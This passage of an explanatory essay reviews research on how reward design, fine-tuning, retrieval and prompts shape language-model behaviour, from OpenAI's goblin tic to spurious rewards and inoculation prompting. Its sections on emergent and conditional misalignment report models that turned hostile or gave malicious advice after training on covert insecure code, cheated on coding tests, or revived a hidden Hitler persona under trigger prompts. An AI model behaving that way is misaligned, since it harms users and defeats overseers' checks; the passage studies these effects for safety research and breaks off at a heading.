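OpenAI argued that a broad internet trend would have spread the goblin mentions more evenly across personalities. This is good evidence against web text as the only cause. But pretraining could also have taught the model to associate nerdy people with talk of goblins. The Nerdy prompt would then have brought out that association, and the mentions would have been just as concentrated even if no reward had favoured them.

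The next two steps are stronger evidence that the reward mattered. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, compared reinforcement learning answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same tasks that did not. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style scored the creature answers higher in 76.2% of the datasets. The investigators also found that mentions rose during training under the Nerdy prompt, and by nearly the same proportion without it, although the reward applied only when the prompt was present.

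Mentions of goblins can rise by the same proportion with and without the Nerdy prompt even when the totals are very different. If mentions per thousand answers tripled from 10 to 30 with the prompt and from 0.1 to 0.3 without it, nearly all of them would still be in Nerdy conversations.

The audit doesn't establish that the reward favoured the creature words themselves, because answers with goblins may also have been more playful in other ways that the reward was designed to favour. Replacing only the creature word in each answer and scoring it again would show whether the word itself affected the score. OpenAI's account includes neither this test nor a training run without the reward.

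The habit then spread through training data. Models generate many of the answers that OpenAI uses for SFT, so a tic rewarded in one round of training can become an example to imitate in the next. The investigators found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in GPT-5.5's SFT data, and identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as further tics. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did. A search confined to GPT-5.5's own rewards could therefore have missed where the habit started.

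OpenAI tried to reduce the goblin mentions at several stages. It retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, and GPT-5.4 Thinking then mentioned goblins less often. For future training, it removed the reward and filtered out data containing creature words. For GPT-5.5, it relied on the instruction telling Codex not to mention goblins or, as The Decoder quotes it, "other animals or creatures" unless they are clearly relevant. OpenAI also published a command that removes this instruction for users who want the goblins back, which suggests that the prompt only suppresses them.

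The evidence that the reward increased mentions of goblins is good, but it does not fully establish that alignment training created the habit. OpenAI gives no figure for the base model, so the reward may have amplified an existing tendency.

### Amplifying one format among several

Outsiders cannot search OpenAI's pretraining text for goblins. Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025), in *Echo Chamber*, avoided this problem by pretraining their own models, with 150 million and 1 billion weights, on public mathematical text. They included up to three sets of solved problems, each with a recognisable format. Solutions in TinyGSM and OpenMathInstruct1 are program code in two different styles, and those in OpenMathInstruct2 are ordinary prose. The researchers then trained the models by reinforcement learning on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, rewarding only correct final answers.

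Further training of a small model pretrained on all three sets amplified one answer format and suppressed the other two. Nearly all the model's answers were in the TinyGSM format before it had finished its first pass through the training questions. Accuracy rose most during the same period. However, the share of problems with at least one correct answer in 64 attempts had fallen slightly by the end of training, probably because the attempts had become more alike.

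Reinforcement learning did not always make a model settle on its most common or most accurate initial format. In one small model, 62% of the initial answers were in the OpenMathInstruct1 format and 28% in the TinyGSM format, but the model settled on TinyGSM. When the researchers doubled the amount of OpenMathInstruct1 in pretraining, the initial shares hardly changed, yet the model settled on OpenMathInstruct1 and its final accuracy was lower. With all three datasets, the larger model settled on prose, which was initially its rarest format and less accurate than TinyGSM. The outcome therefore depended on both the pretraining data and model size.

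In the small model, a stronger penalty for moving away from the original model preserved some of the prose answers and left final accuracy about the same. These results do not show whether reinforcement learning erased the other formats or only masked them.

Choosing a format does not account for all the improvement. A model pretrained only on TinyGSM also improved, and its answers followed the conventions of that set more closely. In the larger model pretrained on all three sets, training on GSM8K raised accuracy on MATH-500, a harder test of 500 problems, from 33.4% to 43.8%. Zhao and colleagues found little or no gain on recent problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition.

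### Rewards with no information

If reinforcement learning mainly amplifies what a model already does, even a poor reward might sometimes help. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested this on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model from Alibaba. Before this training, the model answered 49.4% of the MATH-500 problems correctly.

| Answers that earn the reward | Gain on MATH-500, percentage points |
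|---|---|
| Correct answers | 29.1 |
| Answers that match the model's most common answer | 27.1 |
| Answers that match a chosen wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Answers picked at random, half the time | 21.4 |
| Answers with a result in the requested box | 13.8 |

Reinforcement learning with correct rewards added 29.1 points over no reinforcement learning, but only 7.7 points over the same training with random rewards. The conference version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends training with uninformative rewards like these as a control.

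The gains did not extend to most other model families. OLMo2-7B improved substantially only with correct rewards, and Llama models generally stayed level or got worse with uninformative rewards. Shao and colleagues suspected that the families had learned different ways of solving problems during pretraining. Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65% of its answers, although it couldn't run it. It was right 60.9% of the time with code and 28.0% without. (A table in the same paper gives the second figure as 35.0%, but only 28.0% fits the overall score of 49.4%.) Training with random rewards eventually raised the share of answers containing code to 95.6%.

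A simple formula separates using a good method more often from using it better:

$$\text{accuracy} = \sum_k f_k\, s_k$$

Here $f_k$ is the share of answers that use method $k$, and $s_k$ is how often that method succeeds. *Reshaping Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) compared an instruction-tuned Qwen model with one trained with reinforcement learning in this way. The model trained with reinforcement learning used the most successful methods more often, while each method's success rate was consistent on tasks such as algebra.

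If Qwen2.5-Math-7B's use of code rose to 95.6% while its success rates with and without code stayed the same, its accuracy would rise by 10 points to 59.5%. That is about half of the 21.4-point gain from random rewards. The rest must have come from a higher success rate with code, without code, or both. Shao and colleagues mention less repetition as another habit that training may have amplified.

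Making Qwen2.5-Math-7B begin every answer with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its score by 15.0 points without any training, but doing the same with Llama3.1-8B-Instruct lowered its score by 21.6 points. The reward for a boxed result stopped helping the Qwen model when answers containing Python could no longer earn it. The reward for wrong answers worked as well on MATH-500 with that restriction as without it, so the use of code cannot fully explain why these rewards help.

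Prompting can also account for much of the gain. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a follow-up by some of the same researchers, reports that a prompt unrelated to the task improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 score by 19.4% over the default prompt. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that to support a claim that reinforcement learning improved reasoning, the trained model should at least beat the model before that training when the earlier model has a few worked examples in its prompt. By this standard, much of what looks like amplification may be an ability that the model already had but the default prompt failed to bring out.

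### Clipping, leaked tests or the starting model

It is still puzzling that random rewards do anything systematic. Shao and colleagues used GRPO, a method that samples a group of answers to each question and compares their rewards. The advantage of answer $i$ determines whether training makes it more or less probable:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{s_r}$$

$r_i$ is the answer's reward, $\bar{r}$ is the group's average reward and $s_r$ is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If coin tosses decide the rewards and two of four answers are rewarded, the advantages are 1, 1, −1 and −1. Each answer is as likely to get a positive advantage as a negative one, so its advantage is zero on average, even when most answers are correct.

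Shao and colleagues proposed that clipping causes a bias. GRPO uses clipping to keep training stable: it stops pushing a token's probability upwards once it has risen by a fixed proportion. With a limit of 20%, a token with a probability of 0.5 can rise to 0.6, but one at 0.01 can only reach 0.012. This may favour behaviour that is already common. When the team removed clipping, training with random rewards no longer reliably improved the model, although some runs improved by chance. They left the exact mechanism open in the 2025 version of the paper, but gave clipping as the explanation in a February 2026 revision.

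Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, point to contamination instead, meaning test questions had leaked into the pretraining text. They gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases and gave the right answer to 53.6% of the incomplete problems. The figures for Llama3.1-8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. On LiveMathBench, a newer test, neither model completed any problem exactly.

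Wu and colleagues then generated new arithmetic problems that could not have leaked. Only correct rewards produced steady gains on these, while random rewards made training unstable. They conclude that random rewards had helped Qwen to retrieve memorised answers. The leak is well supported, but the new problems, unlike those in MATH-500, are long calculations with no words to interpret. A method that works on MATH-500 might therefore not help on them even if the model had never seen either test.

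Shao and colleagues' uninformative rewards changed scores on AIME 2025, a competition held after the models' training data ended, by only −0.4 to 4.5 points. This is consistent with the contamination explanation. But *Mirage or Method?* (2025) reports that such rewards helped Llama on two kinds of logic task, although Llama almost never used code before or after training. So the benefit depends on the task as well as the model family, and it does not require reasoning in code.

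*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) claims to have located the layers in which Qwen switches from reasoning to memorised answers. However, it counts a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards. An answer that improved for some other reason would also count as memorised, so the paper is weak evidence that memory explains the gains from training.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) argue in *Exploration vs Exploitation* that neither clipping nor contamination is enough to explain the gains from random rewards. They calculate that the clipping bias is too small to provide a useful signal, and they report that Llama and QwQ models also gain from random rewards. They explain that a stronger model produces fewer wrong answers for random rewards to reinforce, so the rewards do less damage.

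Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, tested whether this is enough. They took two checkpoints of OLMo 2 7B, one from the end of pretraining and one from 5 billion tokens into mid-training, and had each generate a set of answers to synthetic arithmetic problems. They then trained each checkpoint on each set with identical random rewards, running each combination 16 times. This is much like cross-tuning, with two sets of model-written answers in place of two instruction datasets.

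| Source of the answers | Checkpoint trained | Initial accuracy | Average gain, points | Best final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of pretraining | End of pretraining | 2.5% | 0.6 | 9.5% |
| End of pretraining | Early mid-training | 13.5% | 4.5 | 80.0% |
| Early mid-training | End of pretraining | 2.5% | 2.9 | 14.0% |
| Early mid-training | Early mid-training | 13.5% | 13.7 | 57.0% |

The mid-training checkpoint gained more from the same answers and rewards, so the difference cannot be explained by how many wrong answers were rewarded by chance. The 80.0% result is less impressive than it looks, because that single run accounts for about 4.2 of the 4.5 points of average gain. Picking the best of 16 runs by test score also uses the correct answers, even though the rewards do not. The average gains of 13.7 and 2.9 points are a more convincing comparison.

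In another experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced the questions used in training with random tokens. A later mid-training checkpoint scored 20.5% on real problems before this training. Its best run reached 68.5% when the prompts still included an instruction to solve a maths problem, but no run got above 23% when the instruction was also removed. The instruction alone may have been enough to make the model practise habits useful for mathematics.

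Mao and colleagues describe three phases across the OLMo 2 checkpoints. Early in pretraining, even correct rewards brought little improvement. Later, correct rewards helped but random ones did not. In mid-training, random rewards could also produce large gains. Ordinary tests can miss such changes. Two checkpoints both scored 3.5% before this training, but their best runs with correct rewards reached 8.5% and 55%.

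The problems were synthetic, so memorised answers cannot explain all of this. But the mid-training mix included material chosen for particular tasks, and the model may have learned to handle such problems from that material. In that case, reinforcement learning would be amplifying the effects of data selection, as it did in *Echo Chamber*.

*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable rewards, leaves open which explanation is right because the studies differ in their prompts, clipping and models. Part of the disagreement is also about what counts as a gain. Wu and colleagues looked for reliable improvement, while some of Mao's most striking figures come from the best of many runs with varying results.

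### Narrow fine-tuning and broad misconduct

Supervised fine-tuning can also affect behaviour well beyond the kind of task in its examples. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models to write insecure code without telling the user it was insecure. Some of the models then gave malicious advice and expressed hostility to humans in conversations unrelated to code. This broader misconduct depended more on the apparent intention behind the code than on the code itself. It did not appear when the training examples contained the same kind of code but the user had asked for it for a security class.

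One explanation is persona selection. Pretraining text contains many kinds of character, including dishonest programmers, and fine-tuning may make the model more likely to write as one of them. An analogy with probability shows how a small dataset could do this. Suppose the model starts with odds of 1 to 1,000 that the assistant is a saboteur, and that a saboteur is 50 times as likely as an honest assistant to leave a hidden security flaw. After one flawed program the odds are 1 to 20, after two they are 2.5 to 1, and after three they are 125 to 1. The model would then also show the saboteur's other traits, even though no training example contained them.

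The rival explanation is that fine-tuning creates a new tendency, rather than exposing or amplifying an existing one as in persona selection. A general change towards harmful output might be easier to learn than a rule limited to code, and it would affect other subjects even if the model had no existing character to adopt.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found some evidence that earlier training influences which questions get misaligned answers after narrow fine-tuning. Before any such fine-tuning, they recorded the internal activations that test questions produced in the pretrained model and in the instruction-tuned model. These activations could predict how well aligned the answers to particular questions would be after the fine-tuning.

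Fine-tuning could affect some questions more than others even if the weights did not already contain a complete villainous persona, because the effect of a newly learned change would also depend on how the model already represented each question. Zhang and colleagues found only tentative signs that scores before and after fine-tuning were positively correlated. The changes in activations on the training prompts also resembled those on the test questions, which either explanation would predict. None of the learning schedules they tried produced a strong run that learned the narrow task equally well and was better aligned overall, so the broad effect does not seem to be specific to one schedule.

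Changing the pretraining text would be a more direct test. Tice and colleagues already have four base models whose pretraining text differed in how much it said about well-behaved and badly behaved AI. Fine-tuning all four on the same insecure code would show whether the characters in the pretraining text affect how far the misconduct spreads. If all four became equally hostile, stories about AI would be an unlikely source of the hostility, although the models could still be imitating human villains.

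### Less human-like answers

Alignment training can also make a model worse at predicting what people do. For *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) assembled Psych-201, a dataset of transcripts from hundreds of psychology experiments, with 208,021 participants and 25.9 million responses. A typical transcript gives the instructions, then each question with the participant's answer, such as which key they pressed to say whether "seaplane" is a word.

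The researchers measured how much probability each model assigned to the participant's actual responses. The score is the negative logarithm of that probability, so a lower score means a better prediction. For each experiment, they compared a base model with its tuned version using Cohen's *d*, the difference between the two models' average scores divided by the standard deviation.

In the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Olmo 3 families, the base model did better in almost every direct comparison. The average gap was 0.11 for instruction-tuned models, 0.14 for reasoning models and 0.07 for models trained to handle images. These effects are consistent but small, since even 0.2 counts as small by the usual convention. The gap was largest in experiments on language and reasoning. Binz and colleagues suggest that base models learn people's heuristics and errors from text, and that training for correct answers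 then overwrites them.

The gap also grew from one generation of Qwen models to the next.

| Qwen generation | Average gap between base and instruction-tuned models (*d*) |
|---|---|
| Qwen2 | 0.02 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.04 |
| Qwen3 | 0.13 |
| Qwen3.5 | 0.16 |

Base models became better at predicting people over these generations, so the gap could have widened even if the tuned models stayed the same or improved more slowly. Running the same test on Olmo 3's intermediate checkpoints would help show which part of alignment training causes the gap in that family.

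Greater certainty alone does not explain why tuned models are worse at predicting people's choices. A model that puts nearly all its probability on one answer will do badly when someone chooses another, but greater certainty alone would not change which answer it ranks first. Tuned models were also less accurate when the researchers scored only that top answer. An unfamiliar format does not explain the result either, since the tuned models did even worse with their own chat templates.

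Adding details about each participant to the prompt, such as age, nationality and education, made almost no difference to how human-like the answers of base or tuned models were, with effects between −0.02 and 0.02. The failure of one kind of prompt does not show that training has erased the ability to predict people. A better test would be to fine-tune a tuned model and its base model on the same small set of human responses and see whether the tuned model quickly caught up with the base model.

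Further training can improve these predictions. Centaur, a model fine-tuned on responses from an earlier, smaller collection of experiments, predicted people's behaviour on new tasks better, by an average of 0.28. The loss in ordinary assistants therefore seems to come from what their makers train them to do rather than from further training itself.

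## Grounding and prompting

Grounding and prompting usually don't change a model's weights. They are the easiest stages to test, because anyone can add a document or an instruction to the context, see how the answer changes, and remove it again within one conversation. Their effects are also the easiest to mistake for a property of the model, because every test uses some prompt. In the invented café case, one sentence in the system prompt cut the number of endorsed plans from 75 to 15. The weights were the same in both tests, and an investigator who tried only one prompt could have reported either figure as the model's rate of flattery.

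### Documents and images

A company that wants its assistant to answer from company records usually relies on retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). A search program finds passages related to the user's question, and the service places them in the model's context. The results of a web search or a calculation enter the context in the same way.

An image that a user uploads is also only context. But the model can interpret images only because its developers trained it on them. This perceptual grounding changes the weights, so it could also affect the model's behaviour on plain text.

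In *Visual Grounding Helps Learn Word Meanings in Low-Data Regimes*, Zhuang, Fedorenko and Andreas (2023) trained models with and without images on varying amounts of text. Images helped the models learn word meanings when text was scarce, but the benefit mostly disappeared when text was plentiful. An assistant trained on trillions of tokens is well past the point where the benefit faded, so images may add little to its grasp of words. The researchers did not test whether images affect conduct, such as flattery.

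Binz and colleagues' comparison comes closer to measuring behaviour, because it tested how well models predicted people's responses. The models trained to handle images did slightly worse than the base models, but the models in each pair also differed in other ways. To isolate the effect of image training, a developer could train one copy of a base model on captioned pictures and another on the captions alone, then give both the same tests in plain text.

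### When a document contradicts the weights

A retrieved document might give Lyon as the capital of France while the model's weights encode Paris. Which source the model should follow depends on the case. A company's new price list should override the old prices the model learned, but a hoax page should not override basic geography. Most experiments measure context reliance, which is how often a model answers from the document when the document and the weights disagree, without considering which source it should follow.

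Goyal, Baek and colleagues (2024), in *Context-Parametric Inversion*, found that training a model to follow instructions, which ought to increase its context reliance, did so only at first. They fine-tuned three base models with about 7 billion weights each (Llama 2, Pythia and Mistral) on three instruction datasets and tested them repeatedly during training. One test used biographies of 500 real people with some details changed. Another used 400 questions about invented world events, with the answers at varied positions in the text to keep position bias from distorting the results. In a third, the models had to give endings that contradict famous sayings, such as completing "Absence makes the heart grow" with "heavy".

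Llama 2's context reliance rose from 30% to 60% early in fine-tuning, then fell to about 35%. On the invented events, it rose from 40% to almost 90% before declining. Reliance often peaked well before the end of the first pass through the data, and scores on ordinary tests kept rising long afterwards. Telling the model in the prompt to prioritise the context did not prevent the decline.

The checkpoints show a gain of 30 points followed by a loss of 25. Comparing only the base and finished models would show a gain of 5 points and suggest that instruction tuning hardly mattered. The base model relied heavily on memory, and alignment training largely corrected this but then reintroduced it. Someone who saw only the finished model ignore a document might blame the retrieval system or pretraining instead.

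Goyal and colleagues tested several explanations by changing the fine-tuning data for Llama 2, mostly using an instruction dataset called Alpaca.

| Fine-tuning data | Explanation under test | Did context reliance fall after its early rise? |
|---|---|---|
| All of Alpaca | – | Yes |
| Alpaca without examples that name countries or capitals, tested on capitals | The model memorised facts that contradict the test documents | Yes |
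| Only the examples that come with a context, about 30% of the data | Too few examples require the model to use a context | Yes |
| Alpaca without the 25% of examples whose answers were easiest to predict without the context | The context is redundant in many examples | Barely |

The last result suggests that the decline comes from examples the model can already answer from memory, such as a question about which country Lionel Messi plays for, accompanied by an overview of his career. The model can do well on these without using the overview. A smaller dataset doesn't explain the improvement, because the decline persisted when the researchers removed about 70% of Alpaca in the third experiment. They found the same pattern with SQuAD, a reading test in which every passage contains the answer word for word. Reliance fell during training on the full set, but not when they removed the quarter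 of examples that were easiest to answer from memory.

The timing follows from how next-token training works. If $z_y$ is the score a model gives to the correct token $y$ before converting scores to probabilities, and $c$ is the context, then the pressure to raise that score is

$$\frac{\partial \log p(y \mid c)}{\partial z_y} = 1 - p(y \mid c)$$

Early in fine-tuning, a model might give the right answer a probability of 0.1 when it needs the document and 0.6 when it could answer from memory. The pressure from each example is one minus the probability, so the pressures are 0.9 and 0.4, and training mostly teaches the model to use documents. Later, the probabilities might be 0.95 and 0.8, which makes the pressures 0.05 and 0.2. Examples the model can answer from memory now have more influence, and it can improve on them by relying more on what it knows. Goyal and colleagues prove a version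 of this argument for a one-layer transformer under simplifying assumptions. In Llama 2, attention to the context also rose and then fell, though they do not claim that this caused the change in behaviour.

Whether a document is redundant depends on what the model learned in pretraining. The same instruction dataset could therefore reduce context reliance more in a base model that already learned much of the documents' content than in one that learned little of it. This would be an interaction between data selection and alignment training, and cross-tuning could test for it.

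The remedies have drawbacks. Removing redundant examples lowered scores on standard tests, and adding examples with deliberately false contexts helped only on similar tasks. Lee, Yoon and colleagues report in *Instruction Tuning with and without Context* that models trained with supporting documents rely more on the documents they receive and less on stored knowledge, which is a disadvantage when no document is available. In *Dancing in Chains* (2024), fine-tuning the model Vicuna-7B on context-dependent tasks made it more faithful to the context but cut its instruction-following scores by 37.9%. The fine-tuned model gave shorter answers, but its scores still fell considerably when the researchers compared only answers of similar length.

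### Missing evidence and ignored evidence

When an assistant with retrieval gives a wrong answer, the retrieved documents may have lacked the necessary information, or the model may have failed to use it. In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) separate these cases by checking whether the documents support a plausible and definite answer to the question. "Ali lives in Paris" does not establish which country he lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. Adding that he took the train from Paris to Marseille makes the context sufficient.

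Context can be sufficient even if the answer it gives is false. A page that clearly gives Lyon as the capital of France is sufficient context for a question about the capital. A service can therefore check sufficiency before anyone knows the right answer, but the check cannot detect false documents. The result of the check, together with the content of the model's answer, gives a rough guide to where to look for the fault.

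| Documents | Model's answer | Where to look first |
|---|---|---|
| Insufficient | Wrong | Retrieval, and the model's failure to admit that it doesn't know |
| Sufficient and true | Wrong | How the model uses its context |
| Sufficient but false | Wrong, and matches the documents | The quality of the sources |
| Sufficient but false | Right, and contradicts the documents | Nothing to repair here, but the model might also ignore a true correction |

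To apply the definition to large datasets, Joren and colleagues had Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model, judge whether each context was sufficient. Its judgments matched human labels on 93% of 115 difficult cases. In Musique, a set of questions that require combining several facts, 55.4% of the examples had insufficient context, even though the dataset supplies its own documents. A poor score on such a test is therefore only partly due to the model.

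Even with sufficient context, the models often gave wrong answers, usually more often than they declined to answer, so better retrieval would not have solved the whole problem. Retrieval also made them less likely to decline.

| Model | Declined to answer without retrieval | Declined to answer with retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.1% | 52.0% |
| GPT-4o | 34.4% | 31.2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 100% | 18.6% |

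Some of this decrease is desirable, because the documents answered many of the questions. But all the models also gave many wrong answers when the documents were insufficient. Joren and colleagues suggest that any related text may make a model more confident. Asking the same question with an irrelevant document of the same length would show whether this is right.

The leading models were also correct in 35–62% of cases with insufficient context. Many of these answers came from pretraining, and sometimes a document supplied one missing step or the question had only two possible answers. A service that refused to answer whenever its documents were insufficient would lose all of these. Joren and colleagues instead combined the sufficiency label with the model's confidence estimate to decide when to answer. This raised the share of correct answers among those given by 2–10%, although for one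 model on Musique the label brought no improvement.

These models are now two years old, so the rates are a poor guide to current assistants. The method is still useful, but sorting questions by whether their documents contain enough information to answer them does not isolate the effect of the evidence. Questions with good documents may be easier for other reasons, such as being about better-known people. Measuring the effect of the evidence would require asking the same question with the crucial sentence present and then with it removed.

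### Prompt format and the chat template

Changing a prompt's format can change a model's answers even when the meaning stays the same. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) varied details such as spacing, capital letters and the punctuation between a question and its answer. Llama 2 13B's accuracy on one task differed by up to 76 percentage points between formats. Formats that worked well for one model often did not for another, so comparing models with a single format can favour one of them by accident.

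This is a particular problem when comparing base models with assistants. Developers train assistants with a chat template, a fixed layout that marks where each turn begins and whether the user or the assistant is speaking. A base model may never have processed those markers, so investigators often test it in plain text and test the assistant with its template. Any difference between the two then combines the effects of training and format. Invented figures, again for the number of unworkable plans endorsed out of a hundred, show how misleading this can be.

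| Invented model | Plain text | Chat template |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 20 | 5 |
| Tuned model | 25 | 40 |

The usual comparison, between the base model in plain text (20) and the trained model with the template (40), suggests that training added 20 plans. When the format is the same for both models, training added only 5 in plain text and 35 with the template. Both figures are correct, but 35 may exaggerate the effect on flattery if the base model scored 5 with the template because the unfamiliar markers confused it. Testing all four combinations at least shows that the result depends on the format.

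Prompt format affects real models too, as it did in Gupta and colleagues' tests of cue-following in base models. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *On the Loss of Context Awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning*, found that tuned models became worse at extracting information from the user's context when the prompt used the chat template. They link the loss to a bias towards particular roles in the conversation. An earlier version of the paper, *On the Loss of Context-awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning* (2024), reports that few examples in three instruction datasets depended on context supplied by the user. A model trained on such data might learn to give less weight to the user's turn.

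This suggests another possible reason for the decline that Goyal and colleagues observed. The models were learning how to respond to each dataset's template, so some of the decline may appear only when that template is present. A change of format cannot explain the decline, because the template was used at every checkpoint. Running the same checkpoints in plain text would help to separate a general preference for memory from a response specific to the template.

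### Assistant behaviour from examples alone

If a few examples in the prompt can make a base model behave like an assistant, then alignment training may mostly expose abilities that the model already has. Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) argued this in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*. They took answers written by tuned models and checked which token the corresponding base model would have chosen at each position. In more than three-quarters of positions, both models ranked the same token first. The differences were mostly stylistic, such as greetings, transitions and safety warnings.

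That comparison probably understates the effect of tuning. At each position, the base model's context included the tuned model's answer up to that point, which acted as a prompt. Once an answer has begun with a polite refusal, almost any language model will continue the refusal. The few tokens on which the two models differ can therefore determine the rest of the answer.

The team's method, URIAL, is a more direct test. It puts a general instruction and three fixed examples of good answers before the user's request and leaves the weights unchanged. On the team's own set of 1,000 requests, strong base models prompted this way matched or outperformed some of their tuned counterparts.

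Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) later reported in *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* that URIAL fell short of instruction tuning on MT-Bench, an established test of conversation, especially for more capable base models. Adding carefully chosen examples to the prompt narrowed the gap. The remaining gap may come from something the model learned in tuning, or a better prompt might close it.

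URIAL's success is good evidence of a latent tendency in the base models it used, but weaker evidence that ordinary web text produced that tendency. A recent base model may respond well to three examples because it trained on many similar ones in mid-training. To find out, an investigator would need to repeat the test on a checkpoint from before mid-training.

### A prompt that changes what training teaches

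An instruction in a prompt changes only the context when developers use it after training, but it can also change the weights when they use it during training. In 2025, two teams independently described inoculation prompting, in which developers add an explicit request for an unwanted behaviour to the training prompts. When they remove the request after training, the model shows the behaviour less often than if it had been trained without the request.

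In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) rewrote the answers to school maths problems in Spanish and in capital letters, then fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on them. The model learned both habits and carried them over to unrelated requests. When they trained it on the same answers but added the system prompt "You always speak in Spanish" to every example, the model learned to answer in English, often in capitals. When they used the same answers with a prompt about capitals instead, it learned to answer in Spanish in ordinary letters.

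In another experiment, half the training answers were in Spanish and half in French. Without inoculation, the model later answered in Spanish about 60% of the time and French about 40%. Adding the Spanish instruction to only the Spanish half made the model answer reliably in French.

Tan and colleagues think the prompt works by making the behaviour less surprising. Suppose GPT-4.1 would begin an answer in Spanish with a probability of 0.01 under an ordinary prompt and 0.95 when told to speak Spanish. By the formula for training pressure, the pressure to make Spanish more likely is 0.99 in the first case and 0.05 in the second. The prompt already makes Spanish likely, so training pushes the weights less.

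An experiment with invented associations supports the idea that the prompt's meaning matters. A small Qwen model first learned to write in capitals when told "You are Alice" and in Spanish when told "You are Bob". It was then trained on answers in capitalised Spanish. Adding "You are Bob" during this second round reduced the learning of Spanish about as much as an explicit instruction did, while "You are Alice" had a weaker effect on the learning of capitals. These prompts worked only because the first round had stored the associations in the weights.

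The technique also worked against the broad misconduct that can follow narrow fine-tuning. A single prompt, "You are a malicious, evil assistant", greatly reduced this misconduct in models trained on insecure code, reward hacking, and unpopular tastes in art and music. The models still learned the narrow task, such as writing insecure code. A similarly worded prompt that did not mention the fault in the code had no such effect.

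In another paper titled *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tested whether developers can predict which prompts will work. Before training, they measured how strongly each candidate prompt brought out the unwanted behaviour, then compared this with how well the prompt inoculated the model against that behaviour.

| Unwanted behaviour | Model | Correlation between bringing out the behaviour and inoculating against it |
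|---|---|---|
| Code that passes only the visible test | Mixtral Instruct | 0.57 |
| Agreement with wrong answers to maths problems | Gemma 2B Instruct | 0.57 |
| Scoring restaurant reviews by whether they mention ambience | Llama 3 8B Instruct | 0.90 |
| Hostile replies to online posts | Qwen 2 7B base | 0.69 |

These correlations fit the explanation that Tan and colleagues propose, but one result fits it less well. Wichers and colleagues tried four prompts asking the Qwen 2 base model to cheat on coding tests, and none of them produced any cheating before training. The prompts still inoculated the model against cheating. With two of them, the model solved more problems correctly after training than before, although every training example was a cheat. The prompts may have made cheating somewhat more probable without producing it in the sampled answers. Alternatively, the model may have learned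 during training to associate cheating with the request. Measuring the probability of the cheating solutions directly would help to decide between these explanations.

The method can also be fragile. In the maths experiment, one prompt told the model to behave as if the user's solution was right. Replacing the word "Behave" with "Respond" made the prompt much less effective. Preliminary results suggested that longer training could weaken the protection in two of the settings. Inoculation also made two of the six models tested more likely to misbehave when asked to.

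Inoculation prompting is hard to classify as either prompting or training. It belongs to alignment training in the sense that developers choose the prompts in the training examples. But its effect depends on how the model already responds to prompts, and it changes how the model responds to them later.

### When the behaviour comes back

After inoculation, a model can often still produce the unwanted behaviour. *Conditional misalignment* tested several kinds of fine-tuned model, first in the ordinary way and then with prompts that resembled the training data.

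| Model and training | Misaligned answers, ordinary test | Misaligned answers, prompt resembling the training data |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 20% insecure code mixed with harmless conversations | Under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4.1, insecure code that the user had requested for teaching | Near zero | 7.1% |
| GPT-4.1, inoculated against a Hitler persona | 6% | 13% |

The second row qualifies an earlier finding by Betley and colleagues, who found no broad misconduct when the user asked for insecure code for a class. GPT-4.1 did show broad misconduct in this case, but only when the test question also mentioned a class. GPT-4o showed almost none even then (0.3%).

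The models in the third row were trained on 3,000 ordinary examples mixed with 90 harmless-looking answers that match Hitler's biography, such as naming Wagner as a favourite composer. Without inoculation, these models identified themselves as Hitler in 31% of answers to questions in the same unusual format as the 90 examples. The inoculation prompt was "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". It failed in one of ten training runs. In seven of the others, the rate without a system prompt fell to 1% or less, but restoring the inoculation prompt raised it to nearly 100%. Even an instruction never to adopt an unexpected character brought the persona back at substantial rates. A different inoculation prompt produced a much narrower trigger, so these figures illustrate what can happen and are not typical rates.

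The prompts most likely to bring a behaviour back after inoculation prompting may be easier to identify from the model's internal state than from their wording. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that these prompts put the model into a state like the one during inoculated training, and that similarity between the states predicted the behaviour better than similarity between the texts did. The evidence is correlational and covers only two behaviours in Qwen2.5 models.

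One proposed remedy is to teach the model more precisely when the behaviour applies. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) adds the inoculation prompt only to examples that contain the unwanted trait. It gives the clean examples neutral prompts, unrelated statements or instructions that contradict the inoculation prompt, so the model also trains on good behaviour under similar wording.

Training a model on its own answers can also help. *Conditional misalignment* trained GPT-4.1 to give false answers to trivia questions under a prompt that asked for them. When another model had written the training answers, restoring that prompt produced misaligned answers to other questions 21.6% of the time. When GPT-4.1 had written them itself, the rate was 11.6%, and related prompts no longer had an effect. The result is relevant to Anthropic's use of inoculation in reinforcement learning, where a model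 also trains on its own attempts. However, the experiments used only supervised fine-tuning, so they don't establish how often the behaviour would return in Anthropic's models.

### Blaming the prompt for Grok

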